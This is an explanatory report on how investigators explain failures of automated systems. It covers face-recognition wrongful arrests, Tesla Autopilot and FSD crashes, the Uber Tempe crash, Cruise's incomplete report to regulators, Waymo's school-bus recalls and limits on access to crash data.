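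Later counts are higher. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) gave the ACLU's figure as at least 15 in June. It described Jalil Richardson, whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office identified as an "85 percent match" although his time cards showed him at work in another state. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, an entertainment site's summary of a Fox News report, said that Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a legal research group, put the number at 16 or more in September. Osorio was not on the ACLU's April list but may be among the later additions.

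These counts are minimums. A case usually becomes public only if somebody finds out that police used a face search, shows that the match was wrong and tells a lawyer or reporter. A person who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never be counted. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public.

Calculating an error rate also requires a total, such as all the arrests that followed face searches, and nobody has published one for the United States. New York City's police alone made 2,878 such arrests in the first five years of using the technology. Dividing fourteen by that number would be meaningless, because most of the fourteen arrests happened elsewhere and the 2,878 may include false matches that nobody noticed. The counts also can't show how much greater the risk is for Black people. Most of the known victims are Black, but comparing risks would also require knowing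 how many Black and white people police arrested after face searches.

### How well does "leads only" work?

Police argue that face searches help them catch dangerous people and find victims, and that officers treat a match only as a lead. In 2023 the FBI identified or arrested 68 trafficking suspects while working with a US child-protection centre that uses face recognition. London's Metropolitan Police linked live face recognition to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, according to government figures cited in the Eurasia Review opinion piece *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. These are real benefits, but an arrest total does not show how many suspects were guilty or how many police would have found without face recognition.

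An error rate can look low because it is measured against every face scanned. Police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a trial and got 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. They reported an error rate of 0.0009% of faces scanned, but about 4% of the alerts, which are what officers act on, were wrong. Live systems like this look for people on a list, and officers can check someone's identity on the spot. A search for an unknown culprit offers no such quick check, so its errors can go uncorrected for much longer.

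The industry supports the rule that a match is only a lead. Clearview AI, whose software produced the Lipps match, requires police forces to acknowledge that its results are "indicative and not definitive". Jacksonville's sheriff said he would throw an officer out of his office for offering a match as probable cause. However, police had received explicit warnings in at least five of seven wrongful-arrest cases, according to a 2024 ACLU submission cited by Tom's Hardware. Florence police, who arrested Osorio, also had a leads-only policy, according to his lawsuit.

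The known cases are all failures, so they cannot show how often such warnings work. The Lipps lawsuit provides one apparent success. West Fargo police looked at the same match as Fargo police but declined to seek charges because they had nothing to corroborate it, Attack of the Fanboy reported.

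## Why did the Tesla at Williston drive into a tractor-trailer?

A driver may have only seconds to react when a car fails to detect an obstacle, whereas police can take days to check a face match. On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. An oncoming truck turned left across his side of the highway. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which tore off the roof and killed Brown.

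The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The speed limit was 65 mph. Neither Brown nor the car braked or steered away. The car's forward collision warning system and its automatic emergency braking, which brakes by itself when a collision is imminent, were both on, but neither activated. The road was dry, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness who had been driving behind the truck said glare was not a problem.

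Brown's trip had lasted 41 minutes, 37 of them with Autopilot on. Tesla's software treated small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was paying attention. In those 37 minutes, it detected Brown's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and sounded a chime six times. The similar counts suggest that he touched the wheel mainly to clear the warnings. He once went almost six minutes without touching it. His last action was to set the cruise speed to 74 mph, nearly two minutes and more than two miles before the crash.

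Investigators never found out what Brown was doing instead of watching the road. They found no sign of fatigue, alcohol or other drugs. They had no evidence that he was using his phone or a laptop, but damage to the phone and one laptop made those checks inconclusive. Florida police cited the truck driver for failing to give way. He had used marijuana at some point before the crash, but the NTSB could not determine whether it had affected his driving.

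The trailer had no side guard to stop a car from sliding underneath, and US rules did not require one. The airbags did not inflate until the car hit a utility pole 8.4 seconds later, probably because the car had lost so little speed under the trailer. In a post that Charged EVs quoted, Tesla wrote that the car would probably have protected its driver from serious injury if it had hit the front or rear of the trailer. The NTSB thought a side guard would probably not have helped much, because the car was going more than twice as fast as in the usual tests of such guards.

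### Driver assistance, not self-driving

Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, so the common description of the Tesla as self-driving is wrong. That description appears in the headline of The Drive's *Tesla Responds to First Known Self-Driving Car Death* and in Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's timeline of AI failures. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and Autopilot was at Level 2. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The system does the whole driving task only at Levels 3 to 5, within set conditions.

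Autopilot mainly combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which held a set speed and slowed the car behind slower traffic, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Mobileye, an Israeli company, supplied the chip that processed the camera's pictures. Its chairman, Amnon Shashua, called Autopilot "a driver assistance system and not a driverless system" in an interview published by Fortune (2016).

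Level 2 automation leaves the driver to watch for a crossing truck, which matters for judging the error. But the NTSB, citing earlier research, pointed out that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom requires them to step in. Board member Christopher Hart added that the name "Autopilot" could mislead the public. He wrote that airline pilots know they still have work to do when an autopilot is on, but ordinary drivers may conclude that they can stop paying attention.

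A driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and conditions its engineers designed it for. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was for "highways and limited-access roads". A limited-access road has ramps instead of junctions, so no traffic crosses it, but US-27A has junctions and private driveways. The software still treated US-27A as a "preferred" road and would have let Brown set a speed of up to 90 mph. Hart noted that the manual was ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway, and that very few owners read manuals. The NTSB recommended that carmakers make such systems unavailable outside their operational design domains.

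### The camera-and-radar rule

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards and investigates defects, described in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) how the car detected obstacles. The car had a forward-facing camera and a radar, both designed to prevent rear-end collisions. Mobileye's chip classified vehicles using a large set of pictures of them from behind, and the radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. Neither was well suited to detecting the side of a trailer crossing the road.

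Radar can measure how fast an object is getting closer. A truck crossing at right angles moves neither towards the car nor away from it, so the gap closes at the car's own speed, as it does with a road sign or a bridge. A car that braked for every such object would repeatedly brake for road signs and bridges.

Tesla had added a more general braking function. In a statement quoted in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*, the company said that since January 2016 Autopilot had been able to brake for anything that interrupted the road surface ahead, if the radar gave a consistent reading. The NTSB described this as braking for an object that the camera system detects but cannot classify as a vehicle, and said that the radar had to detect it too. According to NHTSA, the car braked automatically only when the camera and radar agreed.

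Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false braking, which can cause rear-end crashes, but makes the car miss more real obstacles. Suppose the camera wrongly reports 1% of harmless objects as obstacles and misses 10% of real obstacles, while the radar wrongly reports 2% and misses 5% (these figures are invented). If their errors are independent, both sensors will wrongly report only 1 in 5,000 harmless objects (0.01 × 0.02), but both will detect only 85.5% of real obstacles (0.90 × 0.95). The table compares this rule with the alternatives.

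| The car brakes when an obstacle is reported by | Harmless objects it brakes for | Real obstacles it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The camera | 1% | 10% |
| The radar | 2% | 5% |
| Either of them | 2.98% | 0.5% |
| Both of them | 0.02% | 14.5% |

Cars pass far more harmless objects than real obstacles. If a car passes 10,000 signs and bridges for every real obstacle, braking on either sensor's report would cause 298 false stops, while requiring both reports would cause two. Requiring both would prevent fewer false stops if the same signs tended to cause errors in both sensors.

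Under this rule, the chance of braking cannot exceed the weaker sensor's chance of detecting the obstacle. If the camera system detects only 5% of trailers from the side, the car will brake for at most 5% of them, however good its radar is.

Other carmakers had not solved this problem either. A research project for NHTSA found in 2011 that automatic braking systems usually recognised a crossing vehicle very late or not at all. NHTSA later asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers, and none said it had designed automatic braking for crossing vehicles in cars up to the 2016 model year. In the agency's track tests, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to an artificial vehicle crossing its path.

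### How much time was there?

The highway crests a slight rise 1,132 feet before the junction, and from there the two drivers could see each other. At 74 mph, or 108.5 feet per second, Brown had up to 1,132 ÷ 108.5 = 10.4 seconds to respond, according to the NTSB. NHTSA estimated from its reconstruction that he could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds.

A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car at about 0.7 g, or 22.5 feet per second every second, so at 108.5 feet per second Brown would have needed 108.5² ÷ (2 × 22.5), or about 262 feet, to stop. If he took 1.5 seconds to react, he would have covered another 163 feet before braking. He could therefore have stopped in time if he had noticed the danger about four seconds before the crash.

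The truck blocked the road for only part of the 10.4 seconds, since the witness saw the Tesla come over the rise before the truck began to turn. The car hit the truck 45 feet 5 inches behind its front end, so the truck had moved about that far since it first entered the car's line of travel. Dividing that distance by the truck's speed gives the time it had been in the way. The truck's speed is unknown because some of the data in its engine computer became unavailable when somebody moved the truck the next day, so the table uses three assumed speeds. It also treats the truck's path as straight.

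| Assumed speed of truck | Time in the car's way | Distance of car when the truck got in its way | If the car had braked at once at 0.7 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 3.1 seconds | 336 feet | It stops 74 feet short |
| 15 mph | 2.1 seconds | 224 feet | It hits the trailer at about 28 mph |
| 20 mph | 1.5 seconds | 168 feet | It hits the trailer at about 44 mph |

So even a system that could recognise the side of a trailer might not have prevented the crash if it reacted only once the truck was in the car's way. The table also does not include the time the system would have needed to identify the truck. The system could still have made the impact much slower.

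An attentive driver had an advantage over such a system because he could have seen the truck turning before it reached his lane. Brown would only have had to slow down. About 26 feet of the truck still had to pass, which at its speed of 15 mph would have taken 1.2 seconds. Braking at only about 0.2 g from five seconds before the crash would have delayed the car by roughly that much.

### The competing explanations

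Tesla published the first explanation on 30 June 2016, in a post reproduced in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016). Mobileye responded within days, and Tesla then replied. The two US agencies reported in 2017.

| Who | Explanation | Type of account |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, first statement | Neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky | Event account that hints at a cause |
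| Mobileye | Automatic braking of that generation was for rear-end collisions, not crossing vehicles | System account |
| Tesla, reply to Mobileye | The trailer's high, white side and a radar signal like that of an overhead sign prevented braking | System account, based partly on inference |
| NHTSA | It found no defect, and braking for crossing vehicles was beyond what the system could be expected to do | System account |
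| NTSB | The truck driver failed to give way and the car's driver relied too much on automation, which Autopilot's design allowed | Event account, with a system account of the driver monitoring and road limits |

If Tesla is right that the white paint and bright sky caused the failure, the car might have braked for a dark trailer. The colour made no difference if, as Mobileye's explanation implies, the system could not handle crossing vehicles at all. NHTSA's track test supports Mobileye's explanation, because the Model S failed to respond properly to a crossing vehicle that was not a white trailer. But Tesla's could still be right, since the general obstacle function might work for some crossing objects and not others.

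Both companies had an interest in how the crash was explained. Tesla emphasised unusual conditions, and Mobileye a limit that it said all such systems shared. They ended their partnership that year, and Shashua told Reuters that Tesla had been "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". Tesla wrote that the radar signal "would have looked" like that of an overhead sign, which suggests that the company was inferring what the radar had received, not reporting a recorded signal.

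When NHTSA closed its investigation, it wrote that doing so did not amount to a finding that no safety defect existed. The agency had found no case in which the system failed to perform as designed, but a system that performs as designed can still be dangerous in use. NHTSA also considered whether Tesla should have expected drivers to stop paying attention. It called a distraction of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable", and decided that Tesla had dealt with the unreasonable risks of misuse.

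NHTSA also calculated that, per mile driven, crashes that set off an airbag fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. But Tesla supplied the data, and the figure covers all driving after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on. It is therefore weak evidence about the safety of Autopilot.

Eight months later, the NTSB judged that Tesla's way of monitoring drivers was not effective. A driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road, and Brown's car had let him drive for minutes at a time without touching the wheel. The two findings can both be true because NHTSA was looking for a defect that might justify further action, while the NTSB was looking for anything that had contributed to the crash.

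None of these explains what in the vision software made it miss the trailer. NHTSA came closest when it noted that the side of a trailer would not count as a "true" target in the chip's dataset. Engineers could have learned more by running the software on pictures of similar trailers and changing the paint, the sky and the height of the trailer one at a time, but neither agency reported such a test.

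### The missing image and Tesla's control of the data

The NTSB never obtained a picture of the crash. The images investigators recovered from the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event, so nobody could check how clearly the trailer stood out against the sky or replay the scene through the vision software.

The car had also recorded its speed, steering and many other measurements. Tesla gave the NTSB data on 53 variables over the 42 hours before the crash, along with error messages. But no commercially available tool could read the data, so investigators had to rely on Tesla's software to retrieve and interpret it. Tesla took part in the investigation and had a lot at stake in the result. The NTSB concluded that nobody could verify such data without the manufacturer, though this doesn't mean that the data was wrong.

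The data contains no record that the system identified the truck. Under the camera-and-radar rule, the camera system might have detected nothing while the radar picked up a large object, or the camera system might have detected something that the software dismissed because the radar signal resembled a sign. Both might also have failed. Each failure would need a different fix, and the published findings do not show which occurred. The NTSB recommended that US authorities define a standard set of crash data for automated cars and make it available to investigators.

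### The same kind of crash at Delray Beach

On 1 March 2019, nearly three years after Brown's death, Jeremy Banner was driving to work in a Tesla Model 3 on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. A truck pulled out of a farm's driveway without fully stopping at the stop sign and began to cross the highway. Banner's car hit the side of the trailer at 69 mph, in a 55 mph zone, and passed underneath, killing Banner, who was 50. According to the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Autopilot was on, and neither the car nor Banner had braked or steered away.

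This time, Tesla gave investigators about six seconds of video from a forward-facing camera and still images from all eight of the car's cameras. The NTSB used the video to estimate the truck's speed at 11 mph. That speed and the position of the impact imply that the truck had been in the car's path for at least 2.6 seconds before the crash. To stop in time, the car would have had to start braking hard about 2.2 seconds before the crash, which left the software roughly 0.4 seconds to identify the truck.

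Tesla told the NTSB that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat", and that its detections never matched the radar data. This account of the system is fuller than any given for Williston because it covers what each part of the rule contributed. But it depends on Tesla's interpretation of its own data and does not explain why the vision software failed to track a large truck visible in the video.

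The Delray Beach crash also weakens the bright-sky explanation. It happened at 6:17 a.m., 27 minutes before sunrise, and the trailer had reflective tape along its lower edge. Evidently a Tesla could miss the side of a trailer even when there was no bright sky behind it. The comparison is imperfect, because the two cars had different equipment and near-darkness can also make detection harder. But after this crash Tesla said that its warning and braking systems were not designed for crossing traffic, which is close to what Mobileye had said in 2016.

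In September 2016, after the Williston crash, Tesla shortened the time that drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning, and made Autosteer unavailable for a while after three warnings. Brown's car could wait between one and five minutes at highway speed before its first warning. By 2019 a Tesla travelling at 69 mph would give one after about 25 seconds. The shorter limit made no difference to Banner, who had switched on Autosteer only 9.9 seconds before his crash. His car detected no force on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds.

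The software still allowed drivers to use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings, although Tesla's manual said the system was for roads without crossing traffic. The five-mile stretch of US 441 around the crash site had 34 side roads and driveways. If Tesla had limited Autopilot to suitable roads, as the NTSB had recommended in 2017, Banner could not have switched it on there. Tesla did not formally answer that recommendation, though five other carmakers did.

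During the investigation of another crash, Tesla argued that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them, and that Autopilot was safe even on undivided roads if the driver paid attention. This fits the definition of Level 2. But Tesla's manual described conditions it had designed the system for, and the NTSB had found that drivers struggle to give the constant attention Tesla's argument relies on.

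NHTSA told the NTSB that it had no plans to check whether carmakers were building in such limits, so the NTSB's finding on Delray Beach was harsher than its finding on Williston. The NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. But it also listed as contributing causes Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use Autopilot and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking for such limits. NHTSA did later investigate whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers engaged. That investigation covered about 2 million Teslas and closed with *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024).

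Banner's family sued Tesla in a Palm Beach court in August 2019, according to Fortune (2023). The case was among the first to claim that Autopilot's software was defective. Tesla's settlement of the case became public through a court filing of 7 July 2025, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, but the terms were confidential. Because the case never reached a jury, no verdict determined whether the software was defective.

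## What have investigators been able to explain about later crashes?

Some later crashes left much better records than the one at Williston, where nobody could show whether the camera system, the radar or both had missed the trailer. The best-documented is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit her at 39 mph.

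The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Uber gave investigators the system's records and a playback of its sensor data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses this data to show what the software did in the last six seconds before the collision.

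### How the software kept losing Herzberg's path

The system combined cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from where things with that label usually go.

When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Suppose an object is 12 feet from the car's lane and, a second later, 8 feet away. The two positions show that it is approaching at 4 feet per second and will reach the lane in two more seconds. The second position alone doesn't show whether the object is moving.

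| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
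| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

From 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated Herzberg as standing still each time it gave her a new label. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would move along the next lane with the traffic, as a car or bicycle normally would. But she was walking across the road. The software could have predicted this from her speed if it had continuously labelled her a pedestrian, but it never did. The NTSB says the design did not account for jaywalkers.

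The sensors had detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 243 feet away from the collision point and needed roughly 140 feet to stop under the system's own braking limits. In the video from the car's forward cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, so someone who had only the video might have concluded that the car had almost no warning.

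### The one-second delay

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) and limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond these limits, the system held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

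The logged speeds imply that the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg at that moment and traveled about 61 feet during the delay. After the one-second delay, a collision was still unavoidable within the braking limits. Uber had designed the system to sound an alert and slow the car gradually in such cases, rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact.

The delay was only part of the problem. The table shows estimates of what would have happened if the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds, assuming that Herzberg's position at impact stayed the same.

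| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Result |
|---|---|
| What the car did | Impact at 39 mph |
| Uber's limits on both force and build-up | Impact at over 30 mph |
| 0.71 g at once | Impact at about 17 mph |
| 0.92 g at once, which police thought the car could manage on that road | Stops about 5 feet short |

So if Uber had removed the delay and kept both limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg hard. Real brakes need a moment to reach full force, so the last two rows slightly overstate how much the car would have slowed. But the table also leaves out the extra time a slower car would have given her to get out of the way.

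Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

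The operator, who was the remaining safeguard, had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

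Investigators gave a full account of the Uber crash and a nearly complete account of the system involved. They identified the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions when its label changed, the braking delay, the limits on braking, and the decision to disable Volvo's system. Uber could act on these findings, and it later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision.

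The log records that the lidar-based labels switched from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle", but not which features of a woman pushing a bicycle caused the switches. Investigators checked the car's speed and movements against Volvo's separate recorders, but relied on Uber's data for the labels because there was no second record of them.

### Mountain View and San Francisco

Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California. It entered the paved triangle between the main road and an exit, then hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver, Walter Huang. An earlier crash had damaged the cushion that should have absorbed the impact, and nobody had repaired it.

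The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributes the crash to Autopilot steering into the triangle "due to system limitations" and to Huang's failure to respond. He was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The NTSB also criticised Tesla's monitoring of drivers, as it had after Williston.

"System limitations" explains much less than the Tempe log does. The NTSB's report includes a photograph of a faded lane marking at the site, which suggests the software may have followed the wrong line. To confirm this, investigators would need to know where the software placed the lane's edges as the car began to drift. They could then replay the approach with the faded line repainted and see whether the car still left its lane.

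The cause of a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 became clear, but Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ran the driverless taxi involved, at first gave regulators an incomplete account. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and therefore made the car pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. This explanation is useful because Cruise could change both how its software recognised a collision and what the car did next.

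Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate criminal case, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. For a time, regulators knew much less about the crash than Cruise did, and no research into neural networks would have changed that.

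### Benavides v. Tesla

Missing information also became an issue in a lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee drove his Model S through a junction at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his phone, Insurance Journal reported. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

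Tesla blamed McGee alone, saying that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages.

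The plaintiffs had spent years asking Tesla for the data that the car's Autopilot computer saved around the time of the crash, and Tesla had said it could not find the data. The Washington Post reported after the trial that an expert for the plaintiffs had examined the computer's memory and found signs that the car had sent the file to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla then found the file on its servers. Its lawyers said the company had made a mistake and had not hidden anything.

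Tesla's explanation may be true, but the plaintiffs could challenge the company's first answer only because the computer had survived and they had found someone who could read it. The verdict does not establish why the car failed to stop, because a jury can hold a company partly responsible for how it designs and sells a driver-assistance system without determining what its vision software detected.

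In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensatory damages, so that limit would be about $128 million.

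The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, also asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that carmakers should not be liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. Its page on the case, last updated in July 2026, lists the appeal as pending. Electrek (2026) reported that dozens of similar cases were under way in other courts.

### Who can see the crash data

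Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which driver assistance or automated driving was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. For example, when a Waymo robotaxi struck a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

NHTSA publishes these reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, the description of what happened, and whether the system was within its operational design domain. Tesla has routinely done so. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified the three deaths in NHTSA's filings and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records. A report that a system was engaged doesn't show that it caused the crash, or even that it was still on at impact.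 Readers would look for those details in the withheld description.

Most new cars in the United States also have an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. In 2024, NHTSA decided to lengthen the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 in future cars, which would show more of what the driver did. But the rule was not written for automation, and does not require recorders to store what a driving system detected or how the system labelled it.

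| Record | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data and software logs | The manufacturer; investigators, often with its help; crash victims, if a court orders it |
| Full crash report to NHTSA | The manufacturer and NHTSA |
| Published crash report | Everyone, without the parts NHTSA withholds |
| Event data recorder | The owner and, with permission or legal authority, investigators who have the right tool |

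After Williston, the NTSB asked US authorities to define a standard set of crash data for automated cars. The reporting order partly meets this request, since NHTSA learns through it that a crash has happened, but it does not give investigators a common format for what the car's software detected. In its 2020 report on Mountain View, the NTSB still listed recording requirements for driving automation as an unresolved safety issue. No general US requirement seems to have followed. If Uber had refused to share its logs after the Tempe crash, investigators might never have learned about the changing labels.

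### The open investigations of Tesla

Tesla's newer driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets as well as motorways. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road. Tesla had 1.7 million paying FSD customers by December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026).

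NHTSA is investigating whether FSD detects when glare, dust or other airborne material reduces its cameras' visibility, and whether it then warns the driver properly. In March 2026 the agency moved this inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it can gather evidence for a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Tesla pointed to a similar problem, a bright sky, to explain the Williston crash, but this time NHTSA is examining whether the system can detect such problems itself.

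In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into cars that ran red lights or drove in the wrong lane while using FSD. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says the investigation initially covered 2.88 million cars. NHTSA was then reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

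NHTSA is also considering a petition about alleged speeding near schools by Tesla's robotaxis, which use an automated version of the software. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the agency estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner's evidence includes three social media videos, and the agency must decide by about 21 January 2027 whether to investigate, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*.

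After individual crashes, investigators still have to ask which systems were switched on. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) says that the driver was reportedly using driver assistance, and that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of such Tesla crashes since 2016.

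On 13 October a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends notes that nobody has independently confirmed this, though the car's logs could. The driver has an obvious reason to blame the software, so his account is weak evidence until somebody checks the logs.

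### Waymo cars and school buses

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. In autumn 2025 its cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing or stop arms out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation.

Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025 it released a new version that predicted other road users' behaviour differently. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Neither feature seems dangerous by itself, which may be why the company didn't catch the combination in testing. Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall in December.

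This was a clear explanation of the system's behavior, and the repair matched it, but the incidents continued. Austin's school district reported five more in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The cars in those five incidents may not have received the update yet, but that cannot explain an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, which the NTSB described in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

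A Waymo car stopped for a bus with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car's system then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the worker replied.

The recall report's explanation doesn't fit this incident, because the car drove on after a worker gave it wrong information. The same violation can therefore have at least two causes, and fixing one does not fix the other. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not explain why the software needed a worker's input on a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight, or what the worker could see.

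On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars, to examine whether the earlier update had adequately repaired them. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. Waymo said it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

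The public cannot check how large the problem is. NHTSA's notice marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to the technology blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A lack of citations also doesn't prove that there were no violations, because somebody has to record a violation and issue the citation. The NTSB's final report may explain more. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months.

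### When one network does the driving

Uber's log contained labels such as "vehicle" and "bicycle" because one part of the software passed them to another, which used them to predict Herzberg's path. Engineers can instead train a single neural network to turn camera images into steering and braking, which developers call end-to-end driving. The network learns from examples of driving, and no intermediate step has to produce a label such as "bicycle".

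If such a car hit a pedestrian, its log might contain the video, the steering angle and the braking force, but no label showing how the software had classified her. Investigators might find no changing label and no rule about path history to correct. Engineers can add an output that names the objects in view, but the network might correctly name a pedestrian there while her presence has almost no effect on the calculations that control the brakes.

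Tesla describes FSD as an end-to-end network. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (November 2026) reproduces the release notes for version 15, which mention a display that replaces "all of the explicit model signals" with a single generated view. Drivers see a realistic picture of the road and the car's planned actions. Teslarati reports that the model that steers the car also produces the picture.

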